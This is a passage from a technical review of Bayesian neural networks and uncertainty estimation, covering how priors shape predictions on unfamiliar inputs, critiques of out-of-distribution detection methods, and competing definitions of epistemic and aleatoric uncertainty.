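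PAC-Bayes bounds help explain why restrictive priors can help. They are upper limits on a model's expected error on new data from the training distribution, and they rise with the error on the training data and with the distance between the posterior and the prior. A prior limited to periodic functions needs little adjustment to fit a sine wave, which keeps the bound low. High uncertainty far from the training data requires a prior with many functions that differ there, and including them can leave less weight for the functions that fit. But accuracy and uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs don't always conflict. In the table for digits and clothing, increasing the squared-exponential kernel's length scale from 1 to 5 improved accuracy and both kinds of detection.

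The periodic model's confidence is a fault only if there is reason to doubt that the process repeats, such as when the only evidence is two observed cycles. If a physical law guarantees the repetition, the forecast a hundred cycles ahead is right, and extra uncertainty would make it less useful.

Suppose a prior gives probability 0.9 to a wave that continues forever and 0.1 to one that follows the same pattern up to x = 12.5 and then takes unrelated values with mean 0 and variance 1. Both hypotheses predict the training data equally well, so their probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1 no matter how many points are observed in the training range. Far outside that range, the predictive variance stays between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on where in the cycle the input falls. The periodic kernel lacks this uncertainty because it gives the second hypothesis zero probability. Adding it requires changing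 the prior, because more data from the same range would have no effect.

### Free weights can damage predictions

In the periodic example, the prior left too little disagreement away from the data, but a prior can also leave too much. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain a surprising result from earlier work with HMC. A Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images than a conventionally trained network of the same design, but on heavily pixelated versions of the images its accuracy was only 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the conventionally trained network.

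Their explanation begins with the corners of MNIST images, which are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it keep their prior distribution, like the weight on the hidden unit for spokes, if the prior treats them as independent of the other weights. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pulls them towards zero instead. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, it has almost no effect on the network trained this way, but each network in the Bayesian average multiplies it by random weights.

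The effect can be large. Izmailov and colleagues gave each weight a prior variance of 1/100 and used noise with a standard deviation of 3. If 100 pixels were black throughout training, the noise in them adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 3 to each hidden unit's input. In a linear model, these amounts would average to zero over the posterior, so the noise would increase the uncertainty without changing the mean prediction. But a ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones. A unit whose input would otherwise be 0 now outputs about 1.2 on average instead of 0, which distorts the input to later layers.

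The problem extends beyond black pixels to any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data, as the difference between bedrooms and bathrooms was in the house-price example. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under an independent Gaussian prior, the matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. Convolutional networks have a similar weakness if such a sum is constant across all the small patches their filters read. In a test on MNIST, noise harmed the Bayesian average but hardly affected ordinary training when it was added along the directions in which training images vary least. The two were about equally robust to noise along the directions of greatest variation.

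The next table gives accuracy on MNIST digits for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. The middle column shows results for an approximation with a separate variance for each weight.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Separate variances | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
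| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Stripes | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The cruder approximation usually did better than HMC, partly because it ignores correlations between weights and so loses much of the harmful variation. Deep ensembles also avoid the problem, since they average several ordinarily trained networks. Very small training sets make the problem worse by leaving more directions unconstrained. With 50 training images, ordinary training reached 66.4 per cent accuracy on digits and HMC 53.4 per cent, but with 1,000 images they were level. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) found the same weakness on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where HMC was generally the least accurate method and ensembles did better.

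The Bayesian network's members disagree about a noisy digit, as claim 2 predicts for an unfamiliar input, and this disagreement could serve as a warning. Izmailov and colleagues reply that a good measure of uncertainty should not indicate near-total ignorance about an image that is still easy to recognise. They also measured calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates, and found that their standard Bayesian networks were much worse calibrated than ensembles under heavy corruption. So the warning was out of proportion, apart from the loss of accuracy.

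Miani uses the same free directions to detect out-of-distribution inputs. His approximate posterior gives a variance of 1 to these directions in weight space, which leave the training predictions unchanged, and a variance of 0 to all the others. He reports state-of-the-art detection with it. This is consistent with the results of Izmailov and colleagues, because if the network is linearised around its trained weights, random changes to the free weights cancel in the mean output, as in any linear model. Disagreement between sampled networks can then signal an unfamiliar input without shifting the mean prediction.

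### A prior that follows the data

Izmailov and colleagues propose reducing the prior variance in the directions where the training inputs do not vary. Their EmpCov prior for the first-layer weights is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The variance of the weights is large in directions where the inputs vary and only ε where they are constant. On noisy MNIST digits, this raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent.

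The EmpCov prior hardly helped when the whole image became brighter or foggier. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior that favours sums near zero. This prior greatly improved accuracy on bright and foggy digits but did not help with Gaussian noise. Neither prior is a complete solution. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the network with the EmpCov prior was still less accurate than ordinary training. When ten pixels encoded the correct label in training but not in testing, EmpCov lowered the accuracy of a fully connected Bayesian network from 90.8 to 87.0 per cent.

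Using EmpCov to improve accuracy can also reduce the uncertainty that would warn of an unfamiliar input. In the house-price example, the variance of the prediction for a house with one bedroom and no bathroom never fell below one half. Under EmpCov with ε = 0.01, that floor drops to 0.005. The model becomes nearly certain that bedrooms and bathrooms have equal weights, although the training set contains no house that could test this. Such confidence is probably wrong for bathrooms, though it is reasonable for corner pixels, where noise has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote. In both cases the training inputs are constant in the relevant direction, so their covariance can't show whether a change in that direction matters.

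### Specifying functions instead of weights

Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that all these failures come from poor priors, and that Bayes' rule gave the correct consequences of those priors. D'Angelo and Henning would largely agree, since their target is the belief that Bayesian inference is inherently linked to detecting unfamiliar inputs. The reply defends Bayes' rule but is little help to anyone using a standard Bayesian network, whose prior seldom expresses a belief that anyone holds. It also undermines the common practice of judging approximate inference methods by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, because a better score is evidence of a better approximation only if the exact posterior would also score well.

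One remedy is to choose a prior over functions and make the network follow it. *laplax* (2025), a software library for Laplace approximations, offers this option because individual weights have no meaning to guide the choice of a prior. The user specifies a Gaussian process, for instance a periodic one, and the library combines it with a linearised network. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) also adjusts the activation functions, and finds that even a network with a single wide hidden layer can then match a chosen prior effectively.

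*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a mathematical obstacle. The usual way to fit an approximate posterior penalizes its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. A network with finitely many weights can represent only a small subset of all possible functions, and a typical Gaussian process prior assigns that subset zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. Many methods avoid this by matching the prior only on a chosen set of inputs. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate the drawback with a 3,000-unit network whose random functions resembled those of a Gaussian process inside the chosen region but not outside it. Someone must therefore decide in advance where unfamiliar inputs might lie, which is close to training on examples of them.

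An architecture with a suitable kernel removes the need to choose a region. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help a learning agent seek out situations it knows little about. The method adds a fixed random function to each of several trainable networks and trains each sum to fit the data. The networks learn to cancel the random functions at the training points, and they disagree elsewhere to the extent that they fail to cancel them. When the fixed functions were random ReLU networks, the disagreement vanished between clusters of training points, as it did for an ordinary ensemble of ten. Those random functions were almost straight lines, so cancelling them at two clusters also cancelled them in between. With random sums of cosines, which approximate a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty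 grew with distance from the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues recommend that kernel only where ordinary distance measures similarity meaningfully, so the difficulty with images remains.

Another proposal replaces the prior on weights with a prior on the distribution that produces the data. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) argues that priors on weights cannot distinguish regions full of training data from empty ones. That claim is too broad, because a cosine network with Gaussian weights does distinguish them. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) applies the proposal to learning agents. Each sample from the posterior is a possible data distribution and leads to a different trained network. On average, a sample mixes the observed data with a base distribution that the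 user supplies, in the ratio n to α, where n is the number of observations and α is the strength of the prior. With 90 observations and α = 10, the base distribution contributes a tenth of the mixture. In a region without data it contributes everything, so the user's assumptions still determine the uncertainty there.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new input. For a yes-or-no question, their prior multiplies the plausibility of each weight setting by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes" that the setting gives at the new input. This factor is about 25 times smaller for a setting that gives 0.99 than for one that gives 0.5, so the prior favors uncertain answers until the training data support confident ones. They also object to relying only on distance from the training data, because a classifier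 trained only near the boundary between two classes may do well far from it, while one trained only at the extremes may fail in the middle.

In six experiments with altered or unevenly sampled photographs, the method was more accurate than SNGP and two other distance-aware methods. The networks were small and were trained on at most 5,000 images. Unlike standard Bayesian inference, which uses one posterior over the weights for every prediction, the method can produce different posteriors for different questions about the same training data.

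## Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a question about uncertainty at all

Better priors and distance-aware features are both meant to make a network unsure of its label when an input is unfamiliar. Researchers often judge uncertainty methods by whether they achieve this. *probly* describes out-of-distribution detection as a standard test in the field, used mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this confuses the question of which label an input should have with the question of whether it comes from a different distribution.

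Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier of cars and trucks that receives a picture of a dog. Its training gave it no reason to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles. Suppose that in the training set cars are about 0.3 times as tall as they are long, trucks are about 0.6 times, and the classifier relies on this ratio alone. It will then confidently label a dog with a ratio of 0.8 a truck. Other networks that learned the same rule will agree, so neither the softmax probability nor the mutual information reveals that the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues observed this in a small network trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, whose confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on trucks.

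### Evidence from features and labels

Some detectors use the network's features instead of its label probabilities. Li and colleagues trained a larger network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy. They then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the usual spread of the features. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, which is an example of feature collapse.

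Li and colleagues built an oracle to find out how much a better score could help. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, information that no real detector has in advance. They treat its error, one minus its AUROC, as the lowest error possible for any method that uses the same features. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the hardest unfamiliar ones came from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes outside ImageNet's standard thousand. Even for the largest model, a vision transformer called ViT-G/14 trained on internet-scale data, the error was over 5 per cent. Calling this error irreducible is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

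Most of the practical difficulty is in addition to that minimum. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, many of which don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required the unfamiliar images. For one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on photographs of textures and of wild plants and animals.

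Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of an oracle's success depends on knowing the particular test set. When they fitted linear detectors to the features of ImageNet classifiers using some images from the unfamiliar dataset they later tested on, the average AUROC was 0.989. When they used only other unfamiliar datasets for fitting, the average fell to 0.917. For CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple score that used no unfamiliar images. Such an oracle largely learns to recognise one dataset, so it is an unrealistic target for a working detector. But the result supports the claim that the useful features depend on which unfamiliar inputs turn up.

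A detector can also score badly because the supposedly unfamiliar inputs were in the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents for this reason, with memos as the unfamiliar class. After retraining without memos, the same detector reached 0.911. With such errors removed, a classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples still outperformed every detector without them in 19 settings, scoring between 0.87 and 1.00.

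Another problem with label probabilities is that they can be uncertain for a familiar image if it is ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard and a mouse, which are both ImageNet classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify ImageNet images with several valid labels. Networks were much less certain about these images than about other ImageNet images, and the networks' uncertainty separated the images with several labels from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

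Li and colleagues also measured how many unfamiliar images a detector would miss with the usual threshold, which passes 95 per cent of familiar images. On average across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, more than 60 per cent were missed. A score that carried no information would miss 95 per cent. Larger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, the miss rate for the plain softmax probability was 83 per cent with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56 per cent with the larger ViT-G/14.

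The same test on language gave even higher miss rates. BART, a language model, had learned from the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3 per cent accurate on familiar sentence pairs. At the same threshold, the test missed 95 to 96 per cent of pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, and 83 to 88 per cent of pairs from QNLI, which come from questions about Wikipedia articles. The SNLI result is no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the change is a covariate shift, and BART should be confident on any pair that it judges correctly. Uncertainty about the label therefore failed to identify where the sentences came from, but this does not show that BART should have been less confident.

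### Teaching a network to be unsure

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar examples to the training set and rewards the network for giving every class the same probability on them:

loss = average loss on familiar examples + α · average loss on outliers against a uniform answer

The constant α sets how much the outliers count. The noise images that Hein and colleagues used in training served a similar purpose. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with a large set of natural photographs as outliers. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. It was also less accurate than the first on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes was more than 10 per cent lower. It had been trained to be uncertain about a wide range of images, and some of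 these evidently resembled shifted images of classes it should have recognised.

A more direct remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups. The extra class works if its examples resemble the inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues point out that in driving, the surprises are different each time.

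### An argument from unlimited data

Li and colleagues argue that these objections hold even for ensembles and Bayesian methods, which separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity in the label. These methods would assign the desk with a keyboard and a mouse high aleatoric uncertainty and low mutual information. In their thought experiment, a model has unlimited in-distribution data, so its posterior collapses to a single setting of the weights. All plausible networks then agree on every input, and the mutual information is zero everywhere. But a dog is still out-of-distribution for a classifier of cars and trucks, so mutual information can't be a measure of whether an input is out-of-distribution.

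They illustrated the argument with a network that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation over its last layer. The earlier layers came from a network trained on ImageNet and stayed fixed. As the number of training examples grew, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with no distribution over its weights.

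Researchers disagree about whether the posterior must collapse away from the training data. It didn't in the house-price example, but that experiment can't settle the question because a distribution over the last layer leaves out any uncertainty about the features. Still, one model in which the posterior collapses is enough to show that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity differ. The straight line is such a model, because its prediction at x = 1,000 becomes practically certain while that input stays out-of-distribution.

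The argument also allows that disagreement can be useful with finite data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and mutual information best detected inputs from other datasets. In tests on ImageNet, *probly* reports that a deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network at the same task. Disagreement was therefore associated with unfamiliarity in these tests, although nothing guarantees that it will be.

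### Adding the probability of the input

If the label probabilities can't show whether an input is familiar, a model could estimate that separately. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose a third category, domain uncertainty, alongside aleatoric and epistemic. They represent it by p(x | D), the probability density of the input given the training data. Multiplying this by the predictive distribution gives the joint probability of an input and its label:

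p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

Suppose a typical photograph of a car has a relative density of 1 and the model gives "car" a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.9. If the dog has a relative density of 0.001 and the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.99, the product is about 0.001. The low density shows that the dog is unfamiliar, even though the model is nearly certain of its label. Aldomà and colleagues argue that predictive entropy can't vary as freely, because the number of possible labels limits how large it can get, however strange the input.

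Aldomà and colleagues tested the idea by discarding the most doubtful images from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones and measuring accuracy on the rest. Weighting the top class probability by the true input density improved accuracy substantially over using the probability alone. A deployed system wouldn't have the true density, so the test doesn't show how much a learned estimate would help. The researchers accept that learning an accurate density for images is very hard. They also concede that the joint probability doesn't reveal the source of the doubt. For example, a typical photograph with a fifty-fifty label and a photograph half as typical with a certain label both score 0.5. Finding out which problem occurred requires looking at the two factors separately.

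### Why a density is not enough

Aldomà and colleagues cite Li and colleagues in support, but Li and colleagues also argue against using densities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is out-of-distribution is

p(OOD | x) ∝ p(x | OOD) / p(x)

The ratio can't be determined from how common an input is in training, because that gives only the denominator. An input that is rare in training has a ratio below one if it is even rarer among unfamiliar inputs, and a common input has a ratio well above one if it is far more common among them.

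Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example in which the training data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data come from a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean. If the narrower Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.1, the unfamiliar inputs cluster where the training density is highest, and a detector that flags low-density inputs has an AUROC of 0.06. Using the ratio of the two densities as the score gives an AUROC of 0.94. The input x = 3 would ordinarily count as an outlier, since the training density there is about 90 times lower than at 0, but only the training distribution could plausibly have produced it.

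The same thing happens with images. Zhang and Wischik describe a well-known result from Nalisnick and colleagues, whose density model, trained on CIFAR-10 images, gave street-view photos of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own test images. Nalisnick and colleagues explained that the house-number photos have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, like the narrow Gaussian.

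A more accurate density model isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues take training data with mean 0 and unfamiliar data with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model is centred on 0 and gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it also flags familiar inputs far below zero. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible, even though the model then fits the training data very badly. Similarly, when they gradually replaced the covariance of a model fitted to real ImageNet features with a generic one, the fit got worse but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

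Densities also depend on how we describe the input. If squares have side lengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, they all have the same density when described by length. When described by area, a square of side 9 has one ninth the density of a square of side 1. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same input stays the same, because changing the description multiplies both densities by the same factor.

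The ratio is the best possible score for detection. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. But it requires p(x | OOD), and nobody knows the distribution of inputs they have not anticipated. Zhang and Wischik show that many existing methods amount to assuming one. Flagging low density amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Flagging high entropy amounts to assuming

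p(x | OOD) ∝ exp(H(x)) · p(x)

where H(x) is the entropy of the predicted label. With two classes, exp(H) runs from 1 for a certain label to 2 for an even split. On this reading, an entropy detector suits unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data but include more ambiguous cases, which is the wrong assumption for dogs that look like trucks.

Li and colleagues want future methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but their formula implies that any such method must make an assumption about that other distribution. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal make the more modest claim that "different from the training distribution" is too vague to be a useful definition. They distinguish four kinds of out-of-distribution data and ask researchers to state which kind a result covers.

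### What disagreement is for

A defender of disagreement can accept all of this and reply that a user wants to know whether a prediction is reliable, not whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that a safety monitor should reject wrong predictions, wherever the inputs come from. When they brightened CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject them all, including the four in five that the network classified correctly.

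Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector by using the true origin of each image, and tested it on 54 combinations of network, familiar dataset and unfamiliar dataset. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

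Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the defence precise using regret, which is the expected loss of a prediction minus that of the best possible prediction for the same input. In the bent-coin example, with models at 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction has an expected log loss of 0.693 whichever model is right, and the right model's own prediction has an expected log loss of 0.325. The regret is therefore 0.368, the same as the mutual information. For any Bayesian model, mutual information equals the averaged prediction's regret under log loss, averaged over the posterior.

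Regret can be zero on a very unusual input. If a network recognises cars so well that it also recognises them at night, its predictions on night images have no regret and it should be confident, even though the density ratio would correctly mark those images as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues agree about cases like this, since they too prefer networks that stay accurate under mild covariate shifts. Using a convolutional network's label probabilities to detect a change of position, for instance, would work against the invariance built into its design.

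If the two aims differ, different methods may serve them best. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty methods by how well they detected unfamiliar images and by how well they identified regret. To measure regret, they used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels per image, and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled CIFAR-10 and 0.04 when they did not. For a task of judging age from faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates regret well. But these tests measured regret only on familiar kinds of image, so they don't show how well disagreement predicts errors after a shift.

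The defence works less well for new classes. No available label is right for the dog, so the confident answer "truck" is an error by Guérin's standard too. If plausible networks agree on that answer, measuring their disagreement won't reveal the error. Regret doesn't help either, because it compares a prediction with the true probabilities of "car" and "truck", which don't exist for a dog. Some covariate shifts raise a similar problem. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a shift can leave the set of labels unchanged and still make the task ill-posed, as when a photograph is too dark to show what is in it. The model should then reject the input instead of generalising to it.

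The table sets out which score suits each purpose, following the analysis by Paplhám and colleagues, and what disagreement between plausible models can contribute.

| Purpose | Ideal score | Role of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Detect inputs from another distribution | Density ratio | An indirect sign |
| Decline to answer when an error is likely | Total expected loss | One part of the score |
| Find where a better model would help | Regret | A direct estimate, if the posterior is sound |
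| Choose a label that reveals most about the weights | Mutual information | The ideal score itself |
| Choose a label that most improves accuracy | Expected fall in error after retraining | A rough guide |

If the purpose is to establish membership, as Li and colleagues understand the task, disagreement has only the indirect role in the first row. It may work well on a given pair of datasets, but someone has to check this for the kinds of input that matter. If the purpose is to flag unreliable predictions, the next two rows still apply, except for new classes. Declining to answer also requires considering aleatoric uncertainty, because a doctor may want to see a scan that is too blurred to read even if every plausible network agrees that the odds are even.

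The last two rows concern the choice of training examples, where knowing the true regret is not always enough. Paplhám and colleagues used the current model's true regret to decide which images to label. On a group of datasets that includes plankton and tree species, with one label per image, accuracy was typically 4 per cent lower than with random selection. For judging age, the same rule reduced the error by 7.5 per cent compared with random selection. Regret measures how wrong the model is on a given image, and labelling that image may correct the mistake without improving predictions for other images.

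Engineers can avoid choosing between the two readings by monitoring both inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, that treats a system's input and output as separate monitoring targets. The input check tests whether an image belongs to the conditions the system was designed for, and the output check tests whether the system's answer is uncertain. The guidance names the system's internal representation of the situation as a third target, because an image can look normal and produce a confident answer even though the features the answer should depend on are missing.

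## What "epistemic" means, and whether more data removes it

Researchers disagree about unfamiliar inputs partly because they use the word "epistemic" differently. Li and colleagues use it for disagreement between the models that the posterior allows. DDU equates it with a low density of training data, and Rügamer wants it to include the spread of the weights. The same learner can have high epistemic uncertainty by one of these definitions and low by another.

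### Two models left

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describe a learner estimating the probability of "yes" for a single input. After training, the only candidate probabilities left are 0 and 1.

If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, this learner has the maximum possible for a yes-or-no question, with mutual information of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it means the number of models that could still be right, the learner has almost none, because training has ruled out every probability except two. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, propose axioms under which uncertainty falls as the set of plausible models shrinks. If it means a low density of training data, we can't tell from the example, because the answer would depend on how much of the data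 lay near this input and how fast the chosen measure rises with distance.

Under the axioms, epistemic uncertainty is largest when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Alamri, Caprio and Brown calculate in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) that the mutual information is then about 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 for the learner with two candidates. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty in both cases.

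Each ranking suits a different purpose. Mutual information measures how much the learner would learn from the next answer, while the number of surviving models is closer to how much it has left to learn altogether. A learner with two candidates, 0 and 1, needs only one answer to settle the probability, since a "yes" rules out 0 and a "no" rules out 1. A learner with a uniform belief learns little from one answer, and even after 100 answers, half of them "yes", its belief about the probability still has a standard deviation of about 0.05.

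Another axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a range of plausible probabilities shifts without changing width. Mutual information violates this axiom, since it falls from 0.030 to 0.027 nats when a uniform belief moves from the range 0.45–0.85 to the range 0.3–0.7. Alamri and colleagues trace this to the log loss, which penalises a given difference between probabilities more heavily near 0 and 1. Under squared error, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the probabilities, which the shift doesn't change, so the axiom holds. They therefore see the axioms as expressing a choice of loss rather than universal requirements.

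The next table applies four meanings of "epistemic" to this example and to two earlier ones. The second column is about the house with one bedroom and no bathroom, after unlimited data on houses with as many bathrooms as bedrooms. The third is about the straight line fitted to a parabola between 0 and 1, also with unlimited data.

| Meaning | Only 0 and 1 left | House without a bathroom | Fitted line at x = 3 |
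|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between plausible models | Maximal | Large | Zero |
| Number of plausible models | Almost none | Large | Zero |
| Distance from the training data | Undetermined | Small | Large |
| What more data of the same kind would remove | All, if the data include this input | Nothing | Nothing |

### Where aleatoric uncertainty ends

Some researchers define epistemic uncertainty as total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty, so its meaning depends on how they define "aleatoric". Even with unlimited data, the line fitted to the parabola has a typical error of 0.075 inside the training range. If aleatoric uncertainty is the error that the best model of the chosen kind still makes, all of this error is aleatoric, even though the labels contained no noise and a quadratic model would remove it completely. If aleatoric uncertainty is instead the spread of the labels at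 a given input, it is zero here, and the error must be epistemic, although more data won't reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues find both definitions in the literature.

*JUCAL* (2026) treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the distribution of labels at an input. Someone who knew that distribution exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several labels remained possible. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can shift, because measuring an extra feature may explain some of the spread in the labels. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines aleatoric uncertainty by the process that produces the data, independently of any particular model. It adds that whether uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

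Even when people agree on how to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise, the two parts may not add up in the units they care about. Suppose the noise in a measurement has a standard deviation of 3 and the error in the model's prediction has one of 4. The variances add up to 25, so the total standard deviation is 5, not 7. The width of a prediction interval is proportional to the total standard deviation, so eliminating the model's error would shrink the interval by only two fifths, even though that error is larger than the noise.

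### A hidden bit

Kendall and Gal (2017) give the most frequently cited definition, describing epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Robin Young proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition is incompatible with the mutual information measure.

The proof uses a world with two possible inputs, X = 0 and X = 1. Before any data arrive, a fair coin toss fixes a hidden bit J. At X = 0, every label is a new coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label always equals J. All the training data come from X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

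Two models are plausible, one for each value of J. They predict the same label at X = 0 and different labels at X = 1. Labels from X = 0 fit both models equally well, so however many are collected, the posterior stays even and the mutual information at X = 1 stays at ln 2. The aleatoric term is zero because J determines the label. A single label from X = 1 reveals J and removes all the uncertainty.

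Young's inconsistency theorem follows directly. Under the measure, all the uncertainty at X = 1 is epistemic. But training data never reduce this uncertainty, so by definition none of it is epistemic. With only two categories, it would have to be aleatoric, yet the measured aleatoric uncertainty is zero. So either aleatoric uncertainty includes something that one observation can eliminate, or epistemic uncertainty includes something that no amount of training data can eliminate. Young credits others with noticing that the source of uncertainty and whether it can be reduced are separate matters. The theorem adds a case in which treating them as one leads to a contradiction.

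Young's solution is to ask which data someone is allowed to collect, and to divide uncertainty into three parts:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the hidden facts were known.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

Young works with entropies, but the variances in the house-price example split the same way. The table shows this split for the price of the house with one bedroom and no bathroom.

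| Training examples | Noise in the price | Removable with more houses of the same kind | Removable only with other kinds of house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000025 | 0.5 |

A single figure for epistemic uncertainty is the sum of the last two columns. Someone who takes it to mean only that the model needs more data may keep buying records of ordinary houses when the model needs records of a few unusual ones.

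Young also asks how fast each source of data reduces the uncertainty when the labels are noisy. Suppose the label at X = 1 matches J nine times in ten. The two models are then the bent coins from earlier, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. Labels from X = 0 leave the mutual information unchanged. One label from X = 1 lowers it to 0.146 on average, and by Young's bound, ten labels lower it to at most 0.006.

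The strict contradiction requires training data with no examples from X = 1, and real training sets rarely lack the relevant inputs so completely. If even a small fraction of the training data comes from X = 1, enough data will eventually reveal J, and the textbook definition holds again. Young proves this, but also that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the fraction. For example, if one training example in 10,000 comes from X = 1, the expected mutual information is still 0.35 nats after 1,000 examples and 0.21 after 10,000. It doesn't fall below 0.02 until nearly 60,000. With a limited number of examples, having very little relevant data therefore has much the same effect as having none.

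### When familiar data add epistemic uncertainty

Young's next theorem gives the exact value of an additional observation Z for predicting an answer Y. On average over the possible data D,

drop in epistemic uncertainty = I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is what Z reveals about J. The second is what Z would reveal about J to someone who already knew the answer. If familiar data can't distinguish the values of J, the first term is zero for every familiar observation, so the drop is never positive and can be negative.

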